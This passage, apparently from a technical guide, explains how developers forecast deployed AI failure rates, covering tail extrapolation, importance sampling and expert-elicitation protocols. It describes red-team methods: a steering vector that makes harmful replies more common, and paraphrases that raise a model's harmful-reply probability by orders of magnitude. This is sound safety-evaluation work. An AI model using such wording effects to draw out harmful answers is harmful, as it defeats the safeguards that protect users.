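1. Estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, P, the chance that a sampled reply to it shows the unwanted behavior.
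2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log P), which rises as the query becomes more dangerous.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to forecast the worst query among many more queries.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. If its slope is −c, it implies a power law for the largest elicitation probability among n queries, P(n):

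−log P(n) is proportional to n^(−1/c).

In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 1,000. Then −log P falls by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast elicitation probability for the worst query is 0.56% among 10,000 queries, 2.1% among 100,000, and 5.4% among a million.

The deployed failure rate per reply is the average elicitation probability, not the largest. If the same power law held for all queries in the example, the average would be about 0.8 per 100,000. Sampling one reply to each of 1,000 queries would give a clean test 99% of the time, and updating the Jeffreys prior on that result would give a mean of 50 per 100,000. The scores could therefore justify a much lower prior than the failure count alone, but only if the power law holds.

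Anthropic tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. For efficiency, most experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer. The evaluation sets had 100 to 1,000 queries, and the simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. For deployments of up to 500,000 queries, Anthropic also forecast the chance that at least one reply gives the harmful answer.

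Real harmful replies can take many forms, so checking for one fixed answer misses most of them. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic instead sampled 100 or 500 replies to each query and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts remained accurate and were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

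All these forecasts cover at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the evaluation, because checking them at a billion queries would cost too much. The evaluation and deployment queries also came from the same distribution, so a developer who uses red-team prompts would forecast the worst result from a larger red team, not from ordinary users. Anthropic lists uncertainty estimates as future work, so the width of a prior has to come from the method's past errors.

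### When the forecast is too high or too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the error of this forecast into parts, each of which shifts the forecast in a direction the developer can partly anticipate.

One part comes from how the method plots the highest scores. It places the worst of M queries at a rarity of 1 in M + 1, which is the correct average for the share of queries at least as bad. But the method fits its line on a logarithmic scale, where the worst query is on average about 1.8 times rarer than that. The error is only about 5% for the tenth-worst query, so the line rises too steeply and the forecast tends to be too high. Other plotting rules can remove this bias, but not the random error from basing a forecast on ten queries.

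The forecast's accuracy also depends on the shape of the scores. The forecast is too high if the scores rise more slowly among rare queries than the straight line does, and too low if they rise faster.

The forecast can also miss an entire kind of input. If a dangerous type of prompt makes up 0.3% of traffic, an evaluation of 44 prompts usually contains none, while a deployment of 891 very likely contains some. The line is then fitted only to the other prompts, and the forecast can be far too low. A better formula for the tail can't fix this, and a test with no failures has the same limitation.

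*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, the conference abstract for this analysis, describes over-prediction as typical and as the safer kind of error. Anthropic's results fit that description, since only 34% of its worst-query forecasts were too low. But when Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven open models on toxic prompts from WildChat, the forecast was too low for all of them. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, although the deployment set had only about eight times as many prompts as the evaluation set.

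To fix this, they fine-tune the model until its worst scores follow the line. A version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared forecast error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. The experiments covered models of up to 8 billion parameters. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that training on a risk score can make it a worse measure of safety, so a developer should check the result with tests not used in training.

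### Estimating rare replies directly

Tail extrapolation needs an elicitation probability for each query, and estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 by ordinary sampling takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling on the model's replies, the same idea that the earlier section on reweighting applied to prompts.

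They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful replies more common. They sample replies from this version and multiply each harmful one by

(probability of the reply under the real model) / (probability under the unsafe version).

The average of these weights, counting harmless replies as zero, estimates how often the real model would give a harmful reply. For example, suppose 30% of the unsafe version's replies are harmful and the weights of those replies average 1/3,000. The real model's elicitation probability is then 0.3 / 3,000, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the unsafe version would contain about 150 harmful replies, whereas 500 from the real model would usually contain none.

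Angell and colleagues tested this on five safety-trained open models and 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per query while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. The ordinary samples also showed that a nearly clean benchmark result can be misleading. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most predictable reply to each query, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. With 10,000 samples per query, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful reply.

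Rewording a query changed its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B had an elicitation probability of about 1 in 8 million, but the most harmful paraphrase had a probability of 28%. That is the worst of 25, so it overstates the effect of a typical rewording. But if users sent the 25 paraphrases equally often, that one alone would bring the average failure rate to at least 1.1%, about 86,000 times the original query's rate.

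A developer with a fixed sampling budget should therefore usually spread the samples over many wordings of a request, phrased as users would phrase them.

Angell and colleagues used 30% of the paraphrases to forecast the worst elicitation probability among the remaining 70%, and the forecasts were close. They split the paraphrases at random, so both groups contained versions of the same original queries. The result therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of requests already tested, but less so for new kinds of request. The method also requires access to the model's weights and has so far covered only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering.

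## How does structured expert elicitation produce a prior?

Some of the numbers in the last two sections could not have come from a test. One is the developer's 90% confidence that a new model fails at most once in 10,000 replies. Another is the ratio for a new kind of red-team exercise, since there is no past ratio to use. People who know the model and its users have to supply these numbers. *Structured expert elicitation* is a fixed procedure for collecting their judgments as probabilities and combining them into one distribution.

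### Why not just ask for a number?

People's answers depend on how they are asked. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) describes an experiment in which he asked people who took his courses two questions: how likely it was that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims in the 2011 census, and how likely it was that they had more than 2 million. About 90 people answered in each order. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both questions. This is *anchoring*, in which people start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little.

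Anchoring is a serious problem when experts estimate deployed failure rates, because the test result is the obvious anchor. An expert who has just heard that 5.7% of red-team prompts failed will probably start from that figure. For GPT-5.4, benchmark failure rates were 60 to 1,200 times the deployed rates, so the expert might need to divide the test result by several hundred.

People also tend to be overconfident. In some studies, only about 65% of their 95% intervals contained the true value, although O'Hagan notes that researchers may have picked questions with surprising answers. He also asked course participants how long a taxi ride might take. The average answer was about 90 minutes, whether he first asked for a time they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of. People seem to give a range that feels very likely, whatever percentage they are asked for.

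Experts also give too much weight to vivid evidence. A red-teamer who spent a month breaking the model can recall its failures more easily than a million uneventful replies.

Meetings add problems of their own. Junior staff may defer to a senior colleague, a forceful speaker may win the argument without knowing more, and a group that wants consensus may end up overconfident. Experts may also interpret the same question differently without noticing. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked people to forecast 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. The agencies that collect the data had checked the wording, but two questions were still ambiguous, and this ambiguity appeared to cause large differences between the answers.

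### Delphi

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the early 1950s, keeps the experts apart so that nobody can dominate. Each expert answers a questionnaire, a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts revise their answers. These steps can be repeated. The original method collected single estimates, but in the *probabilistic Delphi* version, which the European Food Safety Authority recommends, each expert gives a plausible range, a median and quartiles.

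Delphi doesn't require agreement. If the experts still differ after the last round, the facilitator combines their judgments with a formula, such as an equally weighted average. The method's weakness is that experts work alone. In the food safety authority's first attempt, the experts received written instructions by email, and O'Hagan reports that their answers showed they had either not read or not understood them.

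### The Sheffield framework

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, brings four to eight experts together for a discussion. O'Hagan developed it with Jeremy Oakley. It has five steps:

1. The organizers collect the relevant evidence in a dossier, the experts add anything missing, and everyone practices on a trial question.
2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then the median, then the quartiles. The facilitator suggests no numbers.
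3. The facilitator reveals the answers, and the experts explain their differences by pointing to evidence in the dossier.
4. The group agrees on what a *rational impartial observer* would believe after seeing the answers and hearing the discussion.
5. The facilitator fits a distribution to the group's answers, shows the experts what it implies and lets them revise.

In the second step, experts give the extremes first, which makes them consider the full range before they settle on a median. The two extremes also pull the median in opposite directions. The facilitator also asks each expert to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside their range. An expert who would believe the report should widen the range.

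In the fourth step, experts can agree on a distribution without giving up their own opinions, because they only have to judge how persuasive an outside observer would find each argument. O'Hagan says that in his experience groups have never failed to reach agreement this way. But the agreement could be groupthink, so he advises the facilitator to be suspicious if the group's distribution is narrower than the differences between the individual answers and the discussion doesn't explain why.

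A group's judgement can be hard to check afterwards. In one of O'Hagan's own workshops, five experts forecast the change in the rate of long-term illness among people over 85. The group gave a probability of 0.2 to an increase above 4%, although only one expert had individually given it less than 0.25. O'Hagan reports that the facilitator questioned this and the experts had reasons, but the written record omitted the exchange, so a reader couldn't tell whether the figure was defensible.

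If the experts split into two camps, *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) suggests letting each camp agree on its own distribution. The developer can then use the two distributions separately or combine them with a formula.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model uses experts' track records to settle their disagreements. Along with the real questions, experts answer *seed questions*, whose answers only the facilitator knows. For each question, an expert usually gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These divide the possible values into four bins, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

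Let p_k be these expected shares and s_k the shares of N seed questions whose true values actually fell in each bin. The test statistic is

T = 2N × Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k).

The *calibration score* is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. Hanea and Nane note in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (2021) that with ten seed questions the best possible score is 0.83, which an expert gets when the four bins hold 1, 4, 4 and 1 true values. An expert whose bins hold 3, 2, 2 and 3 has 90% intervals that missed the truth six times out of ten, and scores about 0.002.

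An expert could be well calibrated by giving extremely wide intervals, so the model also computes an *information score*. It measures how concentrated the expert's distribution is compared with a flat one over the range of everybody's answers. The weight is

weight ∝ calibration score × information score,

or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The facilitator tries different cutoffs and keeps the one that gives the pooled distribution the best combined score on the seed questions. Calibration dominates the product. If the second expert above were twice as informative as the first, the first would still receive more than 99% of the weight.

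Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions in the same format as the real ones. An AI developer could write them from earlier releases, such as how many replies per million the hate grader flagged in a particular month. Staff who have seen the dashboards can't answer them fairly, so the developer may need outside experts or unpublished measurements.

The answers to seed questions from one release would also be correlated. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that this gives well-calibrated experts poor scores, because one shared surprise pushes many true values into the same bins. In his simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a nominal 5% level. If every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent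 ones.

Suppose an expert answers 20 seed questions about failure categories in one release, and the true values fall in the four bins 0, 6, 10 and 4 times. The usual calibration score is 0.04. If the questions are correlated and carry only as much information as 12 independent ones, replacing N with 12 in the formula raises the score to 0.17 and more than quadruples the expert's unnormalized weight. The model's software includes this adjustment as "calibration power", and Calleo shows how to estimate it from the relationships between the questions. AI failures are likely to be correlated in this way, since GPT-5.2's deployment-to-test ratio was above average in seven of eight categories. Seed questions should therefore come from several releases.

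### IDEA and its four-part question

IDEA (*investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate*) is a two-round variant of Delphi with more discussion. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) follow it in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to estimate the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Experts first study the questions and answer privately. They then see everyone's anonymous answers, discuss them with a facilitator and give a second private estimate. The facilitator averages the second estimates.

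Each question has four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident the expert is, in percent, that the range contains the truth. Because experts choose their own confidence level, they don't have to produce a 95% interval on request, which people do badly. The facilitator then rescales all the intervals to the same level, typically 80%, by

new lower limit = best − (best − lower) × 80 / confidence,

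and similarly for the upper limit.

This rescaling works badly for rare failures. Suppose an expert gives lowest, best and highest values of 20, 50 and 200 failures per million, with 40% confidence. The formula gives an interval from −10 to 350, which the facilitator would have to cut off at zero. Rescaling the logarithms instead gives 8 to 800 per million, which contains only possible rates.

In the Great Barrier Reef study, 76 people in eight groups answered the first round by email, and 58 stayed for the second. Participants caught some gross errors through discussion. One had forecast a starfish density of 60 per survey tow and changed it to 0.6 after looking at the data again. The measured value was 0.14.

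Hemming and colleagues warn that the four-part question doesn't define a probability distribution. It doesn't specify whether the best guess is a mean, a median or a mode, or how the probability outside the range divides between values above and below it. A developer who wants a prior should ask explicitly for the median and for the chance that the true rate lies above the range.

The four protocols treat disagreement differently:

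| Protocol | Contact between experts | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous summaries between rounds | Experts may revise, then a formula averages what is left |
| SHELF | Open discussion led by a facilitator | The group agrees on an impartial observer's distribution |
| Cooke's model | No discussion of the answers | Experts who did better on seed questions get more weight |
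| IDEA | Discussion of anonymous answers | Experts revise privately, then a formula averages, usually with equal weights |

### Writing the question

A question about a deployed failure rate should have an answer that somebody could later look up. For example:

> In the first 30 days after release, how many of every million replies in the consumer chat product will the current harassment grader flag? Count replies before any output filter, in all languages, and include replies to jailbreak attempts.

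Each detail of the question's wording can change the answer considerably. In the reweighting example, adversarial use added 6 failures per million, so an expert who assumed jailbreaks didn't count would answer a different question from one who included them. The phrase "will the grader flag" matters because the flagged rate includes false positives. The wording also has to make clear whether the unit is replies or conversations, and it has to state the period because rates drift from week to week.

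Experts should answer in counts per million. Hanea and Nane report that people estimating very small percentages sometimes give 0% as their 5% quantile, which implies a one-in-twenty chance of a negative rate. They suggest asking for relative frequencies rather than percentages. If that fails, analysts usually replace the zero with a tiny number such as 10^−8. The replacement is harmless for a quantity around 50%, but on a logarithmic scale it is a very strong claim about how low the rate could be. For an expert whose median is 5 per million, a 5% quantile of 10^−8 is 500 times lower than the median.

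Researchers disagree about which quantiles to ask for. Cooke's model normally uses the 5% and 95% quantiles. O'Hagan prefers quartiles and thinks it unwise to rely on the 5% and 95% quantiles, because people judge extreme probabilities poorly. A developer can ask for quartiles, fit a distribution, and then show the experts the 5% and 95% quantiles it implies. High failure rates can dominate the expected number of failures even if they are unlikely, so experts should check the 95% quantile carefully.

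### Rate, ratio or worth of the test

The developer can ask experts for the deployed failure rate itself, as above. Their answer is a complete prior, and this method works even when the test found no failures. But the experts have to combine the test results, prompt difficulty and likely traffic in their heads, and nobody can see afterwards how they did it.

Asking for the deployment-to-test ratio separates these steps. O'Hagan calls this *elaboration*, which means rewriting a difficult quantity in terms of simpler ones that the experts can treat as independent. In his illness workshop, the experts judged only the percentage change in the rate of illness, while the current rate and the future population size came from data.

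Suppose 17 of 300 test prompts fail and an expert thinks the deployed rate is 1/150 of the test rate, with a 90% interval from 1/1,500 to 1/15. Multiplying the test rate by this ratio gives a prior for the deployed rate with a median of about 380 per million. On the log scale, the standard deviation is ln(10) / 1.645, or 1.40, for the ratio and about 0.24 for the test rate. Adding the variances gives a 90% interval from about 37 to 3,900 per million. Even if the developer ran ten times as many prompts, the upper limit would still be about ten times the median, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the expert's ratio.

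The calculation assumes that learning the test failure rate wouldn't change the expert's opinion of the ratio. That may be false, since among the GPT-5 models, the hate benchmark's ratio was highest when its failure rate was lowest. The facilitator can check by asking whether the expert would give a different ratio if the test rate had been 1%. Ratios can also be confusing. Hanea and Nane warn that an unfamiliar framing makes the task much harder, so staff who usually say "the benchmark is 150 times worse than production" should answer in those terms.

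The third possible target is the worth of the test: "How many randomly sampled real conversations would tell you as much about the deployed failure rate as these 300 prompts?" If the test's trial unit is also a conversation, the answer m gives the discount weight directly as

a0 = m / n.

If n is 300, an answer of m = 30 conversations gives a0 = 0.1. If the developer has already reduced n for correlated prompts, the question should use the reduced number. Dividing the quantiles for m by n gives a distribution for a0, which the developer can use in a normalized power prior.

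Like any discount weight, this one can't correct a known bias, so if the experts expect the test to err in a particular direction, the developer should correct for that with a ratio before applying the weight. A test's worth also never appears in later measurements, so it can't serve as a seed question.

The developer can check an expert's answer to the second question against their answer to the third. Under the earlier formula a0 = s² / (s² + d²), a ratio with a standard deviation of 1.40 implies a0 = 0.028, so the 300 prompts are worth about 8 real conversations. If an expert gives that ratio but also says the test is worth 100 conversations, the two answers conflict, and the facilitator should ask which one the expert believes.

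### Two experts who disagree tenfold

Suppose expert A gives 1, 5 and 25 failures per million as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, and expert B gives 10, 50 and 250. In both cases the outer quantiles are a factor of 5 from the median, so a log-normal distribution fits exactly. Its standard deviation on the log scale is

σ = ln(5) / 1.645 = 0.98.

The mean of a log-normal distribution is its median times e^(σ²/2), which is 1.61 here, so the means are 8.1 per million for A and 81 per million for B. Experts' real answers seldom fit a curve this neatly, so software usually picks the closest one by least squares.

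To use the Beta-binomial rule, the developer needs a Beta distribution. For rare failures, the Beta distribution with the same mean and variance is approximately

a = mean² / variance, b = a / mean.

The developer can then combine the experts' judgments in several ways. *Averaging the quantiles* takes the mean of the two 5% quantiles, the mean of the two medians, and so on. *Averaging the distributions*, also called linear pooling, gives each expert's distribution a weight of one half.

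| Prior (failures per million) | 5% | 50% | 95% | Mean | Beta with the same mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 5 | 25 | 8.1 | Beta(0.62, 77,000) |
| Expert B | 10 | 50 | 250 | 81 | Beta(0.62, 7,700) |
| Average of the quantiles | 5.5 | 27.5 | 137.5 | 44 | Beta(0.62, 14,000) |
| Average of the distributions | 1.4 | 15.8 | 175 | 44 | Beta(0.30, 6,700) |

Averaging the two experts' quantiles and averaging their distributions always give the same mean, which here implies about 444 expected failures in 10 million daily replies. But averaging the quantiles does not account for how much the experts disagree. The top of the resulting 90% interval is 25 times the bottom, the same ratio as for each expert alone, and the ratio would still be 25 if B's numbers were a thousand times A's. Averaging the distributions gives a ratio of 123.

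The choice of averaging method matters for decisions. Expert A thinks there is a 50% chance that the rate is below 5 per million. Averaging the quantiles reduces that chance to 4%, while averaging the distributions reduces it to 25%. The chance of a rate above 100 per million is 9% with the first method and 12% with the second.

In her slides *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, Hemming describes averaging experts' quantiles as informative but overconfident, and says that choosing between this and averaging their distributions requires a value judgment. Averaging the distributions is the safer default for a release decision, because a tenfold disagreement between informed people is evidence that the rate is hard to predict.

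A third option, *logarithmic pooling*, raises each expert's density to the power of that expert's weight and multiplies the results. Here it gives a log-normal distribution with a median of 15.8 and a mean of only 26 per million. Williams, Wilson and Wilson avoid this method because one expert who assigns zero probability to a value rules it out for everyone, and because, if the experts' distributions barely overlap, most of the probability can fall on values between them that no expert considered likely.

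Converting to a Beta distribution preserves the expected number of failures but makes the prior far too optimistic about the chance of an almost perfect model. A Beta whose parameter a is below 1 concentrates probability near zero. The Beta for averaged quantiles has a 5% quantile of about 0.5 per million instead of 5.5, and the one for averaged distributions has a 5% quantile of about 5 per *billion*. A developer who needs the prior to be accurate at very low failure rates can keep the log-normal curves and update numerically.

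Another option is to keep each expert's Beta as half of a mixture. The weights then change by Bayes' theorem as deployment data arrive, as with the robust mixtures described earlier. If 5 of the first 100,000 replies fail, matching B's median forecast, B's weight rises from 50% to about 80%.

Overconfidence affects all of these results. If A's range of 1 to 25 is really an 80% interval rather than a 90% interval, σ rises to 1.26 and A's mean rises from 8.1 to 11 per million, while the median stays at 5.

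### Counting the test twice

If the experts have already used the test results to form the prior, updating the prior with those results counts them twice. This can easily happen at an AI company, where the people who know the model best have usually seen its test results.

Suppose an expert's belief about the failure rate before testing matches a Beta(0.5, 999.5) distribution, and the model then passes 520 representative prompts. The correct update is Beta(0.5, 1,519.5), with a mean of 0.033%. An expert who has heard the result may already give this updated distribution. If the developer then adds the 520 passes as data, the prior becomes Beta(0.5, 2,039.5), with a mean of 0.025%. Counting the same tests twice lowers the estimated failure rate by about a quarter without any new evidence.

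The cleanest remedy is to elicit the prior before anyone runs the test and record the date. The experts can still use earlier models' results, as long as the developer doesn't count those results again through an initial prior or a past ratio.

If the experts have already seen the test results, the developer can include those results in the evidence dossier and use the elicited distribution as the final prior for deployment, without updating it on the test again. The dossier then records which evidence the prior already reflects. The drawback is that the experts have weighed the test informally, anchoring on its failure rate.

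Asking experts for the ratio between test and deployed failure rates is a useful compromise. They base the ratio on earlier releases and how the testers chose the prompts, and the new failure count affects the prior only once, through the test rate. This fails if the experts adjust the ratio to reach a deployed rate they already have in mind. A facilitator can reduce that risk by asking for the ratio before showing them the new count.

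Asking experts what they would have believed without the test is less reliable, since people can't easily forget a number. Subtracting the test afterwards works only if the developer knows how much weight the experts gave it. If they counted it in full, the developer would subtract the number of failures, y, from the first Beta parameter and the number of non-failures, n − y, from the second. With 17 failures in 300 prompts and a pooled prior of Beta(0.30, 6,700), the first parameter would become negative. The experts must have heavily discounted the test or left it out, and the developer can't tell which from the subtraction.

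The same evidence can also be counted twice across experts. If A and B both rely on the same red-team report, their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two people with separate evidence. Linear pooling doesn't narrow the prior when two experts give identical distributions, because their average is the same distribution. Multiplying the experts' forecasts as if they were independent observations would narrow the prior with every expert who had read the report. In a discussion, the facilitator has to prevent the same double counting. O'Hagan advises that an argument doesn't become twice as valid because two people make it.

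## How accurate are elicited probabilities, and what have they shown for AI risks?

A fixed procedure can keep experts from counting the same test twice, but it can't ensure that their answers are right. Checking their accuracy requires questions that a later measurement will answer. Cooke's classical model includes such questions, called seed questions, so much of the evidence on accuracy comes from studies that used it.

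### Cooke's method on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens found that teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than its students on both calibration and information when answering technical questions, so the scores seem to reflect expertise. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), they also compared three ways of combining experts across 45 studies: weights based on the seed questions, equal weights, and full weight on the best single expert. The seed-question weights scored highest in 27 studies and beat equal weights in 44.

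The same paper objects that Cooke and Goossens judged the combinations by calibration times information, the formula that sets the weights, and that they calculated this score on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights. Since the facilitator chooses the cutoff that maximizes this score, performance weights are almost guaranteed to beat equal weights.

Cross-validation addresses the second objection. For 33 studies from after 2006, analysts set the weights using 80% of the seed questions, scored the weighted combination on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split (45 splits for ten seed questions). Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins would be about 0.001.

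That test still used calibration times information as its measure. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) looked at point predictions instead, with data from 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Pooling the experts' whole distributions and taking the median of the result improved on the simplest prediction, the average of the experts' medians, by 46% with equal weights and 65% with performance weights. Equal weighting needs no seed questions, so about 70% of the gain is available without them.

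Equal weighting makes sense if experts differ only by luck. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, call this the Random Expert Hypothesis, under which differences in performance come from random stressors and not from lasting properties of the experts. If that were true, weights based on performance on one set of questions would be useless on another, and the 26 wins in 33 are evidence against that. Seniority is a poor substitute for testing experts, because, as Cooke writes in the magazine *Resources*, good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

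Ten seed questions can expose a badly overconfident expert, but they can't reliably separate a good one from a fairly good one. By the binomial formula, a perfectly calibrated expert has a 74% chance of getting at least nine of ten true values inside their 90% intervals. An expert whose intervals contain the truth only 80% of the time still has a 38% chance, and one whose intervals contain it half the time has a 1% chance. Williams, Wilson and Wilson cite an argument by Bolger and Rowe that ten questions are too few to establish whether someone is calibrated, and that detecting a calibration difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgments.

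### Tests of IDEA

The evidence for IDEA, the two-round protocol that most AI studies use, is thinner. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, written by the protocol's developers, reports that IDEA has helped groups predict accurately which research findings will replicate. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that it did well relative to prediction markets in early studies.

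Whether a finding replicates is a yes-or-no question, though, and success at predicting that is weak evidence that the same people could tell 5 failures per million from 50. The Great Barrier Reef study by Hemming and colleagues is closer to what a developer needs, because participants forecast measured quantities. After discussion, a hundredfold mistake in one starfish forecast was corrected, but the new number was still about four times the measured value.

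*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)*, a guide for trials of treatments for rare diseases, acknowledges that nobody can ensure that elicited beliefs are accurate, partly because the choice of experts may bias the results. It recommends comparing the prior with the trial data and deciding beforehand what to do if the two conflict. An AI developer could similarly compare its prior with deployment data soon after release.

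### From a solved puzzle to a real attack

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to estimate a real-world probability from results on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 "capture the flag" tasks, which are hacking puzzles written for competitions. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each task, a rough measure of its difficulty.

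The real-world event was one step of an attack, in which a cybercrime group that had already gained entry to a large American company by email had to develop and deploy malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%, and the experts received that figure as a baseline. For each of five Cybench tasks, shown from easiest to hardest, the experts then estimated the group's chance of success if it had unrestricted use of a language model that could solve that task but none harder.

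The researchers invited 20 experts and 11 accepted, but two of those couldn't attend and two left after the first hour. The researchers also excluded two people who had misunderstood the question. The published table of individual answers has seven experts for the first two tasks and five for the other three. The experts worked in two groups during a two-hour online workshop. They had 15 minutes per task, with seven and a half to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

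These are the averages of the revised estimates in that table:

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

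Murray and colleagues summarize the result as a 30–35% chance of success with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40–65% with a model that solves every task in Cybench.

The two groups read the same descriptions but disagreed about what a solved puzzle shows. Group A thought a model that can solve hard technical tasks would help criminals a lot, because many of them have limited skills. Group B thought real malware development involves many connected problems, which isolated puzzles don't test. A deployment-to-test ratio has to account for this same difference between test tasks and real use.

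Members of each group mostly agreed by the end. On the hardest task, the three people in Group A ended at 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in Group B both ended at 38%. Nobody gave an answer within ten points of the 58% average. A company that convened only one of these groups would have received a narrow range and had no sign that another group would give a very different one.

Discussion probably caused some of this. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had led them to ask whether a task resembled a real network and to pay less attention to how hard it was. But two of the three people in Group B had given the lowest estimates for the first task before discussing it, so the groups may have differed from the start.

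Other features of the study limit how much anyone can read into the numbers:

- Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task, because the tasks came in order of difficulty.
- The question didn't specify whether the model could solve the task once or reliably, and experts assumed different things.
- The fastest solve time partly measures tedium. Unbreakable took people three times as long as Network Tools, but the experts thought it slightly less worrying.
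- The published answers are single percentages, without the ranges that IDEA normally asks for, so they show how much the experts disagreed but not how unsure each one was.

Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles won't settle the disagreement. They recommend tests closer to the real risk, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

### Fifty estimates per expert

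A larger project, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), built nine models of cyberattacks, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step in the attack.

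Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine models, a ransomware attack on a small company. That model has ten factors, and the experts had to estimate each at five levels of AI capability. IDEA asks for four numbers per estimate in each of two rounds, which makes 400 numbers, plus written reasons. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed. The researchers describe the work as taking weeks or months, even after they left out every step that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

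To combine the answers, they ran a simulation many times, each time picking one expert at random and using that expert's distributions for all the factors. Drawing each factor from a different expert would often have combined one person's high estimate of the number of attackers with another's low estimate of damage, and much of the disagreement would have averaged out. A developer who estimates a deployed failure rate from several elicited factors should sample the same way.

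The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest that this may be because a probability can't exceed 1. A deployed failure rate is a probability, but choosing between 5, 50 and 500 per million is more like estimating the number of attackers.

There were also signs of inattention. One expert gave a value a third as large as the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer at all five capability levels. Experts didn't always give a wider range when their best guess was far from the group's average. The rank correlation between that distance and the width of the range averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts.

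For the other eight models, the researchers replaced the human panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it five *personas*, descriptions of imaginary experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values. On the ransomware model, which had both panels, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. However, its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the resulting estimate of total risk was sometimes more than ten times lower. Errors compound when factors are multiplied, so if three are each 70% too low, their product is 37 times too low.

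The language-model panel also sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI. In two of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 appeared to reduce expected harm below the level without AI. The researchers attribute this partly to the panel's narrow ranges, which cut off the high values that had raised the baseline average. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### Testing a panel of language models

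*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tests the same idea more systematically. Lorenz and Fritz point out that a three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months. Their rerun of the ransomware elicitation with GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost $11. Five personas answer separately, another copy of the model summarizes the answers anonymously, and the five answer again.

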